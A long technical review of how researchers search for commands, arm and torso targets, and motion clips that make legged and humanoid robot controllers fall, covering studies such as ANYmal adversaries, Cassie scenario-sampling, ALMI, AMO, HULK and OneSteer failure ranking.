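Shi and colleagues then used the attacks to continue training the stronger controller in simulation. Each practice run had a 5% chance of including the learned adversary instead of ordinary random disturbances. They kept this chance low because a robot that faces the adversary too often can become overcautious.

A new adversary trained against the improved controller could not topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator added further disturbances. The extra training barely affected performance, changing the average error in following velocity commands by at most 0.008 m/s on four types of terrain.

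The failed re-attack is encouraging, but the new adversary was the same type as the old one and may have missed the same weaknesses. In the experiment with the planted weakness to sideways pushes, retraining fixed only the side that the first adversary had attacked.

The retraining also used all three kinds of input at once, so it does not show how much training on adversarial commands alone would improve a controller.

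### People with joysticks

Shi and colleagues tested whether people who know robots could find dangerous commands without these methods. They asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simpler controller in simulation. The robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s. Volunteers used joysticks to push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and to override its sideways command by up to 0.5 m/s and its turning command by up to 0.5 rad/s. Each volunteer had five minutes after learning the controls.

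Only three succeeded, and in their successful attacks the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A learned adversary toppled it in an average of 1.38 seconds, and the robot was rolling faster as it fell. To make the comparison fairer, the adversary was limited to changing its inputs five times a second and had no access to the joint readings.

The comparison still favours the adversary, because it had practised against this controller throughout its training and the volunteers had only five minutes. The contest also does not show how many people could make a robot fall with commands alone, because the volunteers could use pushes as well. The result suggests that a few minutes of trying things with a joystick is a poor safety test, since 97 of the 100 volunteers could not make the robot fall even though its controller had never trained with random pushes.

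### Falls from commands alone on two legs

Commands alone have made two-legged robots fall. Two years before the ANYmal attacks, *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) tested controllers for three simulated robots. Rabbit is a simple walker that moves in a vertical plane, Cassie is a pair of legs, and Digit is a humanoid with arms.

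Their method maps the commands that a robot can safely follow. In the simplest case, each test has two numbers: the robot's current speed and the new speed that it is told to reach. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a grid of all combinations and assume that every one is safe.
2. Pick a combination and simulate up to ten seconds of walking.
3. If the robot falls, remove that combination, along with any others from which the robot has been seen to reach the same state.
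4. Run the next tests close to the failure.
5. Stop when enough runs in a row have produced no falls and nothing new.

The required number of clean runs is

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, this gives 342 runs. If the robot survives them all, we can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 2% of runs drawn the same way from the remaining set would end in a fall.

The robots had different weaknesses. Rabbit could speed up to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when told to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. One Cassie controller was unsafe both when speeding up and when slowing down abruptly. In an example from the paper, a robot walking at 0.2 m/s fell in three of ten trials when told to walk at 0.8 m/s. A change of this size is well within the ANYmal adversary's range, although here it came in a single step.

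Weng and colleagues also switched the command back and forth between the lowest and highest speeds that a controller could follow. One Cassie controller survived slow switching because it had time to reach each speed. It also survived very fast switching because it hardly responded and kept walking at its current speed. It fell at frequencies in between, which a test of only the slowest and fastest switching would have missed.

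The same problem affected a real humanoid. Weng and colleagues report that frequently moving the speed joystick back and forth could make the physical Digit fall when it was running its manufacturer's controller. A firmware update seems to have fixed this. They mention the falls in passing and give no number of trials, but their report is the most direct evidence that ordinary velocity commands can topple a real humanoid.

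The controller, rather than the robot's physical limits, probably caused some of the simulated falls. In tests of speed changes on slopes, one of Digit's two controllers survived every combination of speed change and slope that the other survived, plus some in which the other fell, so the robot's body was capable of staying up in those cases. However, the test counted only falls and did not check whether the robot reached the new speed. The better controller may have survived some commands by not following them, as Cassie did when the command switched very quickly.

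This method is a search because it resamples near failures, but it covers only step changes and regular back-and-forth patterns in forward speed, which two or three numbers can describe. It does not cover irregular sequences or sequences that combine forward, sideways and turning commands. Because the search space is small, mapping each type of test for one Digit controller took an average of only 619 runs, or less than two hours of simulated walking.

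### Whether a smarter search always helps

In a second paper, *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) prove that starting a search with the most extreme commands does not help in general. If a tester knows nothing about a robot, so that every conceivable response to every test is equally likely, all orders of testing find failures equally quickly on average.

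Real controllers differ from random tables because their failures tend to lie next to each other, like Cassie's band of unsafe switching frequencies. Testing near a known failure therefore helps. The theorem shows that a search is efficient only if its assumptions suit the controller.

One controller for the Cassie robot was most vulnerable to pushes from the rear left and another to pushes from a different direction, so a test order that quickly toppled the robot with one controller would have taken longer to topple it with the other. In one case, while slowing down at 0.2 m/s, the robot with the first controller stayed upright after a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after a push of 10. Weng and colleagues say such reversals were rare in the controllers they tested.

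If velocity commands behave the same way, comparing two trackers on a list of commands that toppled only one of them would be unfair. Each tracker needs its own search with the same budget.

### Sweeps on current humanoids

Recent humanoid studies mostly use sweeps, which test every command on a grid without concentrating on failures. *SuperMimic* (2026), which describes a whole-body tracker for the Unitree G1, reports the largest sweep, with 672 velocity commands and four trials of each. In each trial, the simulated robot started from standing and received one fixed command for five seconds. The grid reached 2 m/s forward, 1.32 m/s sideways and 3.35 rad/s of turning.

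*SuperMimic* compares two ways of teaching the robot to follow velocity commands. One version learned only by imitating the robot's responses to recorded human motion. For seven commands, it fell in all four trials. All seven combined walking with a turn of at least 2.8 rad/s (about 160 degrees per second), and the training recordings contain almost no such movement. The other version was also trained on random commands from the whole range. *SuperMimic* reports no command that made this version fall in every trial, so the robot is probably physically capable of handling all seven.

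In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a controller for Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the G1. After training on about three hours of human walking and running, the controller fell in some regions of the command grid. Further training on commands outside the recordings improved its coverage of the grid. The finished controller was still least accurate on commands that the recordings covered poorly, such as fast diagonal walking.

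These sweeps suggest where a search should look first, but both grids set at least one of the three speeds to zero, so they contain no command that combines forward, sideways and turning motion. They also hold each command constant, so a robot that passes every point could still fall when the command switches between two points, as Cassie did.

Simulation seems to match the real robot well, at least for steady commands. When Zhang and colleagues told Atlas to turn on the spot at 3 rad/s, its steady turning speed was off by about 0.5 rad/s in simulation and 0.4 to 0.6 rad/s on the real robot.

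Hand-written tests can cover sudden changes in commands. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests four-legged robots with maximum-speed commands, emergency stops and abrupt diagonal changes. These are sensible choices, but an engineer has to think of each one in advance and could easily miss a case like the intermediate frequency that toppled Cassie.

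### Random commands

Other humanoid studies draw their test commands at random. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid followed velocity commands in 1,024 runs of 30 seconds and fell in 21 of them, or roughly once every 24 minutes of walking.

*ReLoco* (2026) reports that a real humanoid, Tiangong 3.0, followed random commands outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling. A robot that falls once every 24 minutes on average would have about a two-in-three chance of doing the same, and even one that falls every three or four minutes would have about a one-in-twenty chance.

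In the outdoor test, the Tiangong robot could receive a turning command of up to 3 rad/s, but never more than 1 rad/s if it was also walking forward. All seven commands that consistently toppled the simulated G1 combined walking with much faster turns, so the outdoor test left out the kind of command that a search would probably try first. The lower limit may have been a reasonable precaution for an expensive robot, but it limits what the clean result can show.

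### Random noise after adversarial training

In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) applied the ANYmal training method to TopA, a two-legged robot that is 70 cm tall and weighs 20 kg. They first trained a walking controller for 1,000 rounds. Then they froze it and trained an adversary against it for 200 rounds, before freezing the adversary and training the controller for another 200. They repeated this cycle five times. The adversary altered the velocity command and the robot's sense of which way is down, and applied forces to the feet.

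To test the result, they told the simulated robot to walk forward at 0.5 m/s and added random noise to the command. They ran 100 trials at each of four noise levels:

| Turning noise (rad/s) | Success without adversarial training | Success with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 79% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 73% |

The noise in the commanded walking speed rose at the same time, from 0.1 to 0.7 m/s. At the highest level, it was larger than the original command, so the robot could be told to walk backward at one moment and forward at more than twice the intended speed at another.

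The difference at high noise is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The adversary altered three things during training, and the study did not separate their effects. The study also did not test a controller trained on random command noise, which might have done just as well because the test itself used random noise. Finally, the five cycles gave the controller 1,000 extra rounds of training, which may have helped regardless of what the adversary did.

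The test also used random noise instead of searching for noise that would exploit the controller's weaknesses, so 73% is an average, not a worst case. Maslennikov and colleagues had a trained adversary, but they do not report how often it could use commands alone to make the robot fall when the finished controller was running.

### The missing experiment

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to optimise only a sequence of velocity commands to make a humanoid fall. The TopA study comes closest, but its adversary also used false orientation readings and foot forces. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 against an adversary that chose when to attack, but the adversary disturbed the robot's sensed state and the controller's output.

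Compute is unlikely to be an obstacle. A five-second sequence with a new command every 0.2 seconds has 75 numbers, few enough for a black-box search, and the simulated runs are short. Existing results suggest starting with fast turns while walking, movement in all three directions together, and reversals at intermediate frequencies. A second tracker could serve as the witness for each fall.

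## Experiments that vary arm and torso targets

An arm or torso target can make a standing robot fall even if every joint stays well within its limits. Moving toward the target shifts part of the robot's weight, and the legs have to absorb the resulting forces.

### How an arm movement upsets balance

Suppose a 35 kg robot has arms that weigh 6 kg together, and reaching forward moves the arms' centre of mass by 0.25 m. The whole robot's centre of mass then moves forward by 6 × 0.25 / 35 m, or about 4.3 cm. In the earlier example the toes were 12 cm ahead of the ankles, so the reach uses up more than a third of that margin before the robot picks anything up.

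Speed makes it worse. To stop the arms at the end of the reach, the shoulders pull them back, and the arms pull the body forward with equal force. If the rest of the body stays still, the upward force of the ground has to act at a distance

p = x + (m_a a h) / (M g)

ahead of the ankles. Here x is the forward position of the robot's centre of mass, m_a the mass of the arms, a their deceleration, h their height above the ankles and M the robot's total mass. If the arms are 0.8 m above the ankles, speed up for half of the reach and slow down for the other half, the results are:

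| Duration of the reach | Deceleration | Required position of the ground force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 m/s² | 5.7 cm ahead of the ankles |
| 0.5 seconds | 4 m/s² | 9.9 cm |
| 0.3 seconds | 11 m/s² | 20 cm |

The final pose is the same each time, but the fastest reach would need the ground to push up 8 cm beyond the toes, so the body starts to tip. The robot may not fall, because the tracker can push the hips back or make the robot take a step.

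Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TOP*, deal with this problem by training a network to slow down upper-body motions that would otherwise exceed what the leg controller can withstand. They note that a robot may lose its balance several frames after the movement responsible, so their network plans ten steps ahead. An adversary that scored each arm target only by its immediate effect could therefore miss the one that caused the fall.

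Arms can also help a robot balance. In *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot that could move its arms freely had a success rate about 23% higher under strong pushes than one with fixed arms. The arm movements also reduced the twisting force on the supporting foot, which made it slip less. A robot that has to hold its arms in a commanded pose can't recover this way.

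Some designs ignore the effect of the arms on the legs. *SEEC* (2025) assumes that the arms are light enough for their reaction forces to be negligible, and that the leg controller can withstand any disturbance they cause. The example above suggests that these assumptions are reasonable for slow arm movements but risky for fast ones.

### Training the legs and arms against each other

*Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ALMI, a method that trains two controllers for the Unitree H1-2, a full-size humanoid. The leg controller receives a velocity command and sets target angles for 12 leg joints. The upper-body controller receives a reference pose and sets targets for nine joints, four in each arm and one that turns the waist.

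In theory, the leg controller π_l and the upper-body controller π_u play a zero-sum game over r_l, the reward for walking as commanded:

max over π_l of min over π_u of E[ Σ_t r_l ]

A second game reverses the roles, so the upper body learns to follow its reference while the legs disturb it. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that the game approaches an equilibrium if both sides learn by a particular gradient method.

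The experiments used a simpler method because the full version would need four networks in each round. While the leg controller learns, the upper-body controller stays frozen and performs motions from AMASS, a large collection of human motion-capture data. The theorem does not cover this version because only one controller is learning.

The training gets harder as the leg controller improves:

1. The leg controller first learns to walk without any arm motion.
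2. The robot then walks while its upper body performs each motion in the library. The method records how long the robot stays up and sorts the motions from easiest to hardest.
3. Training starts with a group of 40 motions at the easy end of the list.
4. If the robot survives for at least 80% of the maximum episode length on average, training moves on to the next 40 motions. If not, it moves back by 80.
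5. At the hard end of the list, the amplitude of the motions increases by 0.05 and training returns to the easy end. If the robot is struggling even with the easiest motions, the amplitude decreases by 0.01.

The amplitude α is between 0 and 1, and it scales each joint's distance from its default angle q₀:

q_target = q₀ + α (q_ref − q₀)

The method re-sorts the list from time to time, because a motion that was hard for an early controller may be easy for a later one.

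While the upper-body controller trains, the leg controller stays frozen and receives random velocity commands. The range of these commands widens as the upper body tracks its reference motion more accurately, up to 0.7 m/s forward, 0.5 m/s sideways and 0.5 rad/s of turning. Three rounds of this alternating training took about 17 hours.

### Why ALMI is a curriculum

ALMI's "adversary" is mainly a training curriculum. The method identifies harmful motions when it sorts its motion library by survival time, but it switches to easier motions if the robot falls too often. An adversary looking for falls would keep using the harmful ones. ALMI also cannot create new motions or time an arm swing for when the robot is on one leg.

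Shi, Liu and colleagues also trained an adversary to control the upper body and minimise the leg controller's reward while the leg controller was still learning. They tried two limits on the adversary's strength, one ten times the other, and the survival rate was zero with both. They found that without constraints, the upper body could end episodes early or hit the robot's own legs.

In another experiment, the upper-body and leg controllers each maximised their own reward while minimising the other's. The robot survived 96.1% of difficult tests when both controllers opposed each other weakly, and 35.2% when the upper-body controller's opposition was strong and the leg controller's was weak. Training failed in the other two combinations.

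So a strong adversary can stop the leg controller from learning. It is unclear whether one could topple the finished controller, because Shi, Liu and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against it. That experiment would need limits on arm speed and on contact with the legs, or the adversary would probably find only movements that are violent or make the robot hit itself.

### How well ALMI worked

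The main simulated test used 1,122 human motion clips at three difficulty levels. The hardest level included speeds of up to 1.3 m/s forward and 0.6 m/s sideways, or turning at 0.6 rad/s, all above the speeds used to train the leg controller. The levels also differed in ground roughness and in whether outside forces pushed the robot.

| Version | Survival, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
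| ALMI, leg controller from round three | 100% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Leg controller from round two | 100% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| Leg controller from round one | 100% | 92.7% | 87.4% |
| No curriculum: random motions at full amplitude | 99.95% | 96.5% | 84.8% |
| One controller for the whole body | 99.9% | 97.6% | 94.9% |

At the hard level, giving the robot full-sized arm movements from the start worked much worse than building up to them with a curriculum. The effect of alternating between the two controllers is less certain, because the later leg controllers also had more training. A single controller for the whole body came within 2.3 percentage points of ALMI at the hard level.

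These are averages over ordinary human motions. The clips behind the remaining 2.8% of failures would be good starting points for a search, since small changes to them might cause falls more reliably.

The physical H1-2 walked while performing arm motions, swung a tennis racket, carried a 5 kg box and used a vacuum cleaner. Shi, Liu and colleagues did not report a fall rate for these demonstrations. They found that the learned upper-body controller was more stable while the robot moved, but replaying the arm angles was more accurate while it stood still. They acknowledge that ALMI performs less well in very dynamic whole-body tasks such as dancing.

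### Torso targets outside the training range

ALMI can turn the robot's waist but cannot bend it forward on command. *AMO* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for the Unitree G1 that accepts commands for the torso's height, yaw (turning), pitch (bending forward or back) and roll (leaning sideways).

A torso target does not specify the leg movements that it requires, such as moving the hips back or bending one knee. AMO works out these movements in advance. Li, Cheng and colleagues combined arm poses from human motion with random torso targets, and an optimiser found matching leg and waist angles by minimising

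L = L_state + L_control + L_CoM + L_torso + L_height

The first two terms discourage extreme states and large control efforts. L_CoM keeps the centre of mass close to a stable position, and the last two terms penalise missing the torso and height targets. The optimisation also limits the forces at the feet and assumes that both feet are on the ground.

A small network then learns to reproduce the optimiser's solutions fast enough for real-time use, and outputs a suggested posture for the legs and waist. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, follows this posture while keeping the robot balanced and walking. The solved postures could show that standing targets are achievable, at least within the optimiser's model of the robot. They are weaker evidence for walking targets, because the optimiser only considers postures with both feet on the ground.

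Li, Cheng and colleagues compared how far the torso could move with four methods. One of the baselines was AMO without the suggested posture. Another controlled only the waist joints, and the third was ExBody2, an earlier tracker that imitates human motion. In degrees, the ranges were:

| Method | Yaw | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMO | −89 to 91 | −26 to 90 | −27 to 27 |
| Without the suggested posture | −52 to 51 | −27 to 62 | −22 to 21 |
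| Waist joints only | −88 to 90 | −26 to 30 | −20 to 18 |
| ExBody2 | −6 to 0 | −12 to 27 | −4 to 4 |

The waist joint can bend forward by only 30 degrees, so AMO gets the other 60 from the legs. Its training included roll targets of up to 40 degrees, but the torso reached only 27.

The suggested posture reduced height error the most. While the robot stood, the average height error was 11.7 cm without it and 1.5 cm with it. Average yaw error fell from 18 to 8 degrees and pitch error from 11 to 7. AMO's torso errors were slightly larger during walking, and its speed error was 0.18 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the version without the suggested posture.

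AMO also followed some targets outside its training range. It trained on yaw of up to 90 degrees in each direction and followed targets of up to about 115 degrees. It trained on heights between 0.5 and 0.8 m and tracked targets down to 0.4 m. The version without the suggested posture stopped following yaw and pitch targets before they reached the edge of the training range, and it barely responded to height targets.

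So a target outside the training range is not necessarily dangerous. However, the results measure how closely the torso followed each target and do not include a fall rate. They also show each direction separately. A robot that can turn 115 degrees and crouch to 0.4 m may still fall when it does both at once.

### Starting with small arm movements

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to carry heavy loads. It introduces arm targets without an adversary, so it is a useful comparison with ALMI.

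The researchers started with 48,233 single frames from 252 human motions and kept only the angles of the 14 arm joints. In training, each simulated robot receives a random frame as a fixed pose target. At first, each arm joint moves only 30% of the way from its default angle to its target angle.

After each episode, the amplitude c changes according to how long the robot lasted:

- If it lasted more than 4 seconds, c rises by 0.01, up to a maximum of 1.
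- If it lasted less than 0.8 seconds, c falls by 0.01, but never below 0.3.
- Otherwise, c stays the same.

A robot therefore needs at least 70 successful episodes to reach full amplitude. The rule doesn't require ranking the motions, but it is easy to satisfy. The target changes only every 3 to 8 seconds, so a robot may need to survive just one arm movement for the amplitude to rise. It could fall during the next movement at 5 seconds, and the episode would still count as a success.

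The movements are also gentle. The arms take one second to blend into each new pose and then hold it. In the earlier example, a one-second reach needed less than half the distance to the toes, while the same reach in 0.3 seconds went well beyond them. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that covering many stable poses does not show that the robot can handle the transitions between them.

Their training also applies forces to the wrists, with a separate curriculum for force strength. Raising the force on each wrist from zero to 40 newtons tripled AMO's combined error in walking and turning speed, from 0.68 to 2.11, the largest increase among the five controllers tested. An arm target that is safe with empty hands may therefore be unsafe when the robot is holding something.

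Other projects use similar curricula. *HAFO* (2025) progresses from simple to complex upper-body motions. *PILOT* (Cui, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first trains a G1 to walk, then adds changes in height, torso orientation and finally arm targets. The range of each widens as training continues.

### Average practice and the worst sequence

All of these curricula are designed to improve performance on typical commands, even when they eventually include large movements. Under the formula in *PILOT*, only about one target in 200 for a given arm joint is in the outermost tenth of its range, even at the highest difficulty. If the targets for two joints are independent, both are that extreme about once in 45,000 draws. The combination may also cause a fall only when the robot is at a particular point in its step.

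It makes sense to practise such combinations rarely if they are uncommon in use and difficult to learn. But a person or an AI model reaching for a distant object could command them repeatedly, and good average results would then be a poor guide to the robot's risk of falling.

A search would take the finished controller and look for a short sequence of arm and torso targets that makes the robot fall. A sequence of five pose changes takes 70 numbers for the 14 arm joints and 20 more for height and three torso angles. The total of 90 is close to the 75 in the velocity search suggested earlier. The search should also limit how fast each target can change.

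### Combinations that remain unsearched

The existing tests cover different parts of the problem. ALMI's robot walks quickly while moving its arms, but it does not bend its torso, and ALMI tests walking and turning speed separately. AMO's robot bends its torso much further, but AMO suggests postures on the assumption that both feet are on the ground. The simulated tests in *HULK* combine arm poses with walking at up to 0.5 m/s and torso tilts of up to about 14 degrees. *PILOT* covers a wider range of torso postures, but its simulated comparisons report average tracking errors instead of falls.

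None of these studies searches for the worst sequence in any of the following cases:

- **Fast walking with a deep bend.** The torso moves the centre of mass forward, and the robot has less time to place its next foot.
- **Turning while both arms swing sideways.** The arms and the turn can twist the supporting foot in the same direction and make it slip.
- **Crouching, leaning and reaching together.** Each target may be safe alone, but together they can move the centre of mass beyond the feet or leave the legs too little room to correct it.
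- **Reversing an arm or torso target during a step.** The reaction force may arrive while only one foot is on the ground, and a second reversal could come before the robot has recovered from the first.

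## Finding failures in libraries of whole-body motions

Motion libraries are the easiest place to look for reference motions that make a robot fail, because they already hold thousands of complete, realistic motion-capture clips. Most search methods work poorly when they have to build a whole-body motion number by number. The simplest search replays every clip in simulation and records the failures.

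### Replaying every clip

The simulator starts the robot in the first pose of each clip. The tracker follows the motion until the clip ends or the robot meets the failure condition, and a log records the clip's name and the time of any failure. Someone then watches the failed attempts and looks for a cause.

The replay itself takes little time. *OneSteer* (2026), which presents a tracker for the G1, reports that replaying 1,000 clips averaging 6.4 seconds, once each, took about eight minutes in total on a single graphics card. Starting the simulator took up more than half of that time.

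Luo and colleagues show two of the few held-out clips on which SONIC failed. One is a "zombie crawl", a floor movement that they say exceeds the robot's kinematic limits (the poses its joints allow). The other is a cross-legged sit, which requires long contact with the ground in a pose far from those in the training set. They conclude that sustained or complicated ground contact is still difficult for SONIC.

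Neither example is clearly a fall. A robot already on the floor cannot fall much further, and SONIC's failure rule is based only on height errors. If the explanation of the zombie crawl is right, no controller could reproduce it exactly, but Luo and colleagues do not report trying a second controller. SONIC can crawl on its elbows and knees at up to 0.5 m/s, so the difficulty is specific to this crawl.

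The failure on the cross-legged sit may have a different cause. If the filter that removed seated activities from SONIC's training data also removed sitting on the floor, the tracker had little chance to learn the pose.

Some failures occur because the simulation lacks objects that the motion requires, not because the tracker is weak. In one test in *OneSteer*, the best version of the tracker failed on 18 of 512 held-out clips. All 18 needed objects such as stairs, ladders or tall boxes, but the simulation had only a flat floor. Every other tracker in the comparison failed on them too. Someone reading only the log would see a 3.5% failure rate and could mistake it for a weakness in the tracker.

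### Five attempts at each clip

Simulated trials include random variation, so the same clip can fail in one trial and succeed in the next. In the *OneSteer* experiments, 16–18% of the clips that failed in one run succeeded in another run with different random numbers. A list of failures from a single replay therefore includes some clips that the robot usually completes and omits others that it sometimes fails.

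In *Extreme-RGMT*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 tracker on 3.1 hours of motion. They then cut the motion into clips of at most ten seconds and made five randomised attempts at each clip. They counted a clip as "mastered" if the robot completed at least four attempts, and as "challenging" otherwise. The mastered clips totalled 2.82 hours and the challenging ones 0.28 hours. The challenging clips had faster movements and more time in the air.

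Five attempts are still few. If the robot fails a motion 30% of the time, it has about a 53% chance of completing at least four of five attempts, which would count as mastering the motion. That imprecision is acceptable for sorting training data, but a 30% failure rate would be alarming on a real robot.

Ma and colleagues kept the challenging clips for a second stage of training, in which 80% of the simulated robots practised them. The others repeated clips the tracker had already mastered, with a penalty for departing from the original tracker's actions, so that the tracker would not lose its existing skills.

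On difficult motions from AMASS, including butterfly kicks and aerial cartwheels, the first tracker completed 18.18% and the final one 90.91%. The simulated robot was therefore physically capable of most of the motions that the first tracker had failed. This holds even if the final tracker had practised the same clips, because a single success shows that a motion is possible. The test set may have been small, though, since the percentages match 2 and 10 successes out of 11.

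A physical G1 provides further evidence. It completed 90% of 20 attempts at four acrobatic AMASS motions, one of them an aerial cartwheel.

The quality of the reference may also affect whether a tracker completes a motion. OmniXtreme, another tracker for acrobatic motion, completed every clip in a set with carefully cleaned references. It completed only 36% of AMASS clips of the same kinds of movement, which were retargeted without that cleaning. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to reference quality, but the cleaned set came from OmniXtreme's own motion library, so familiarity could explain part of the difference.

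They found a similar problem in their own recordings from a suit with inertial sensors, which measure motion less accurately than cameras. Most of the training data for these clips came from failed attempts. When the training program reused the more successful pieces of each attempt, the success rate rose from 45.5% to 86.3%. So a clip can keep failing because the tracker has too few good attempts to learn from.

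### Practising where the robot fails

The adaptive sampling mentioned earlier also relies on failure records, collected while the tracker is still learning. Liao and colleagues describe one such sampler in detail:

1. Divide the motion into S bins of one second each.
2. For each bin s, divide the number of failures by the number of episodes. Average this rate over time, so that one unlucky training round has little effect. Call the result r̄_s.
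3. Add part of the failure rates of the next few bins, because the mistake that causes a failure often happens shortly before it.
4. Mix the result with an equal share for every bin, so that the tracker keeps practising the easy parts.

In symbols, the failure-based share of bin s is

p_s = Σ_u γ^u r̄_{s+u} / Σ_j Σ_u γ^u r̄_{j+u}

where u runs from 0 to K − 1 and j runs over all S bins. K is the number of bins that count toward each total, and γ sets how quickly their weight fades. The final probability of starting an episode in bin s is

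p′_s = λ/S + (1 − λ) p_s

where λ is the fraction of practice that the sampler spreads evenly.

Suppose a five-second clip contains a jump in its fourth second, where the robot usually fails. The numbers below use the illustrative values K = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2.

| Second | Smoothed failure rate | After adding later seconds | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 18% |
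| 3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 41% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

Uniform sampling would start 20% of episodes in each second. Here, 72% start in the third or fourth second. No failures occur in the second before those, but 18% of episodes still start there because a bad run-up can ruin the jump.

Liao and colleagues compared training with and without this sampler. On three sequences several minutes long, the tracker trained with uniform sampling still failed after 30,000 rounds, at a cartwheel in one, a spinning jump in another and a balance in the third. With the sampler, the tracker completed all three within 10,000 rounds. The robot and the references were the same, so the earlier failures came from the training method.

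The sampler is a limited search because it chooses where in a clip to start but never changes the motion. Its failure rates also come from a tracker that changes every round, so listing the finished tracker's failures requires a separate replay at the end.

Impossible clips can waste much of the practice. If 100 of a library's 10,000 bins are impossible and always fail, while the rest fail 1% of the time, practice proportional to the failure rate spends about half its time on the impossible bins. SONIC's sampler caps the failure rates to limit this effect.

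### Removing segments that keep failing

Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *X-WBC*, also use failure-based sampling, but they delete the segments that fail most persistently. They trained one controller for nine humanoid models on about 200 hours of motion from BONES-SEED, the public part of SONIC's motion collection. The training program removes a one-second segment if it meets all of these conditions:

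- Training has run for at least 500 rounds.
- The segment has had at least 96 attempts.
- Its failure rate has reached 98%.
- It has hit the sampler's cap at least 32 times.

They sensibly justify this rule by noting that persistent failure can be a sign of bad retargeting, incorrect contacts or a physically infeasible motion, none of which more practice would fix.

The rule requires strong evidence that the current tracker fails, since a 98% failure rate over exactly 96 attempts allows at most one success. But all the attempts come from one network at one stage of its training, so they are much weaker evidence about what the robot's body can do. The cartwheel that kept failing for 30,000 rounds under even sampling turned out to be possible, and a rule based on failure rates could have deleted it long before then. The *X-WBC* sampler makes such mistakes less likely by giving difficult segments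 extra practice first.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many segments the rule removed or what those segments contained, so it is unclear whether the rule mostly discarded damaged references or also removed difficult motions that the robots could have learned.

Losing a few feasible motions may be acceptable in training because it saves so much computation, but the removed segments are among the most useful in the library for safety testing. An operator or a planner may still issue something similar after deployment, and the tracker will have stopped training on it. Removal can also distort later results. If a test uses only the remaining segments, the success rate rises even if the tracker has not improved.

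A better approach would be to remove these segments from training but keep them in a separate file with the likely cause of failure. The witness test described earlier can distinguish between some of the causes.

| Likely cause | Example | What to do with the clip |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation lacks an object | Climbing stairs on a flat floor | Add the stairs or exclude the clip |
| Retargeting damaged the motion | A foot far below the floor | Repair it for training and keep the original as a test |
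| The tracker needs more practice | The cartwheel in the tests by Liao and colleagues | Return it to the training set |
| The robot's body cannot do it | The zombie crawl, if Luo and colleagues are right | Stop training on it, but test how the robot fails |

The last group is worth testing because some ways of failing an impossible command are more dangerous than others. The robot might stop short of the commanded pose and stay balanced, or it might fall while trying to reach it.

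### Ranking clips without simulating them

*OneSteer* describes a way to predict which clips will fail without simulating the robot's attempts. The method relies on an unusual feature of the tracker, which can give different outputs for the same input. The tracker contains a *generator*, a neural network that takes in a set of random numbers, called noise, along with its other inputs and produces a plan for roughly the next second of movement. A second network then turns the start of the plan into joint targets.

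For a motion that the generator has learned well, the noise should make almost no difference. If different noise leads to very different plans, the generator probably has not learned the motion properly. The method measures this disagreement as follows:

1. Feed the generator a moment from the clip, as if the robot were already in exactly the right pose.
2. Generate eight plans from eight sets of noise, keeping everything else the same.
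3. Measure how much the planned angle of each joint varies across the eight plans.
4. Repeat this ten times per second of the clip, for up to ten seconds.

The disagreement at step k is

σ_k = (1 / |H||J|) Σ_h Σ_j std_n( q_{k,h,j}^(n) )

Here q is the planned angle of joint j at a future moment h in plan n, and std_n is the standard deviation across the eight plans. H is the set of future moments, leaving out the first four in each plan, and J is the set of joints. The clip's score S is the 95th percentile of all its σ_k values:

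S = Quantile_0.95({σ_k})

A ten-second clip has 100 such values, so the score is high only if the plans disagree for about half a second in total. Using a percentile keeps one odd moment from dominating the score, but it could also hide a very short dangerous moment.

#### Why disagreement reveals errors

The noise contains no information about how the motion will continue. *OneSteer* uses this fact to split the generator's expected squared error into three parts:

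E‖f(ε, c) − X‖² = tr Cov(X | c) + ‖f̄(c) − E[X | c]‖² + E‖f(ε, c) − f̄(c)‖²

In this equation, c is the robot's state and the reference, ε is the noise, f(ε, c) is the plan, X is what actually happens, and f̄(c) is the plan averaged over all noise. The first term is uncertainty that no generator could remove. The second is *bias*, the error of the average plan. The third is the variation among plans.

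Large disagreement among the eight plans therefore means that the generator has avoidable error, but error is still possible when disagreement is small, because all eight can contain the same mistake. Whether a poor plan leads to a failed motion also has to be tested, since the equation does not include balance.

#### How well the ranking works

The tracker attempted each of 7,884 clips from its training library once in simulation and failed on 537 (6.8%). Among the 2% of clips with the highest disagreement scores, it failed on 90%, or about 142 of 158.

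The table compares several ways of ranking the same clips, using at most the first ten seconds of each. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen success.

| Ranking method | Failures in the top 2% | Chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among plans | 91% | 83% |
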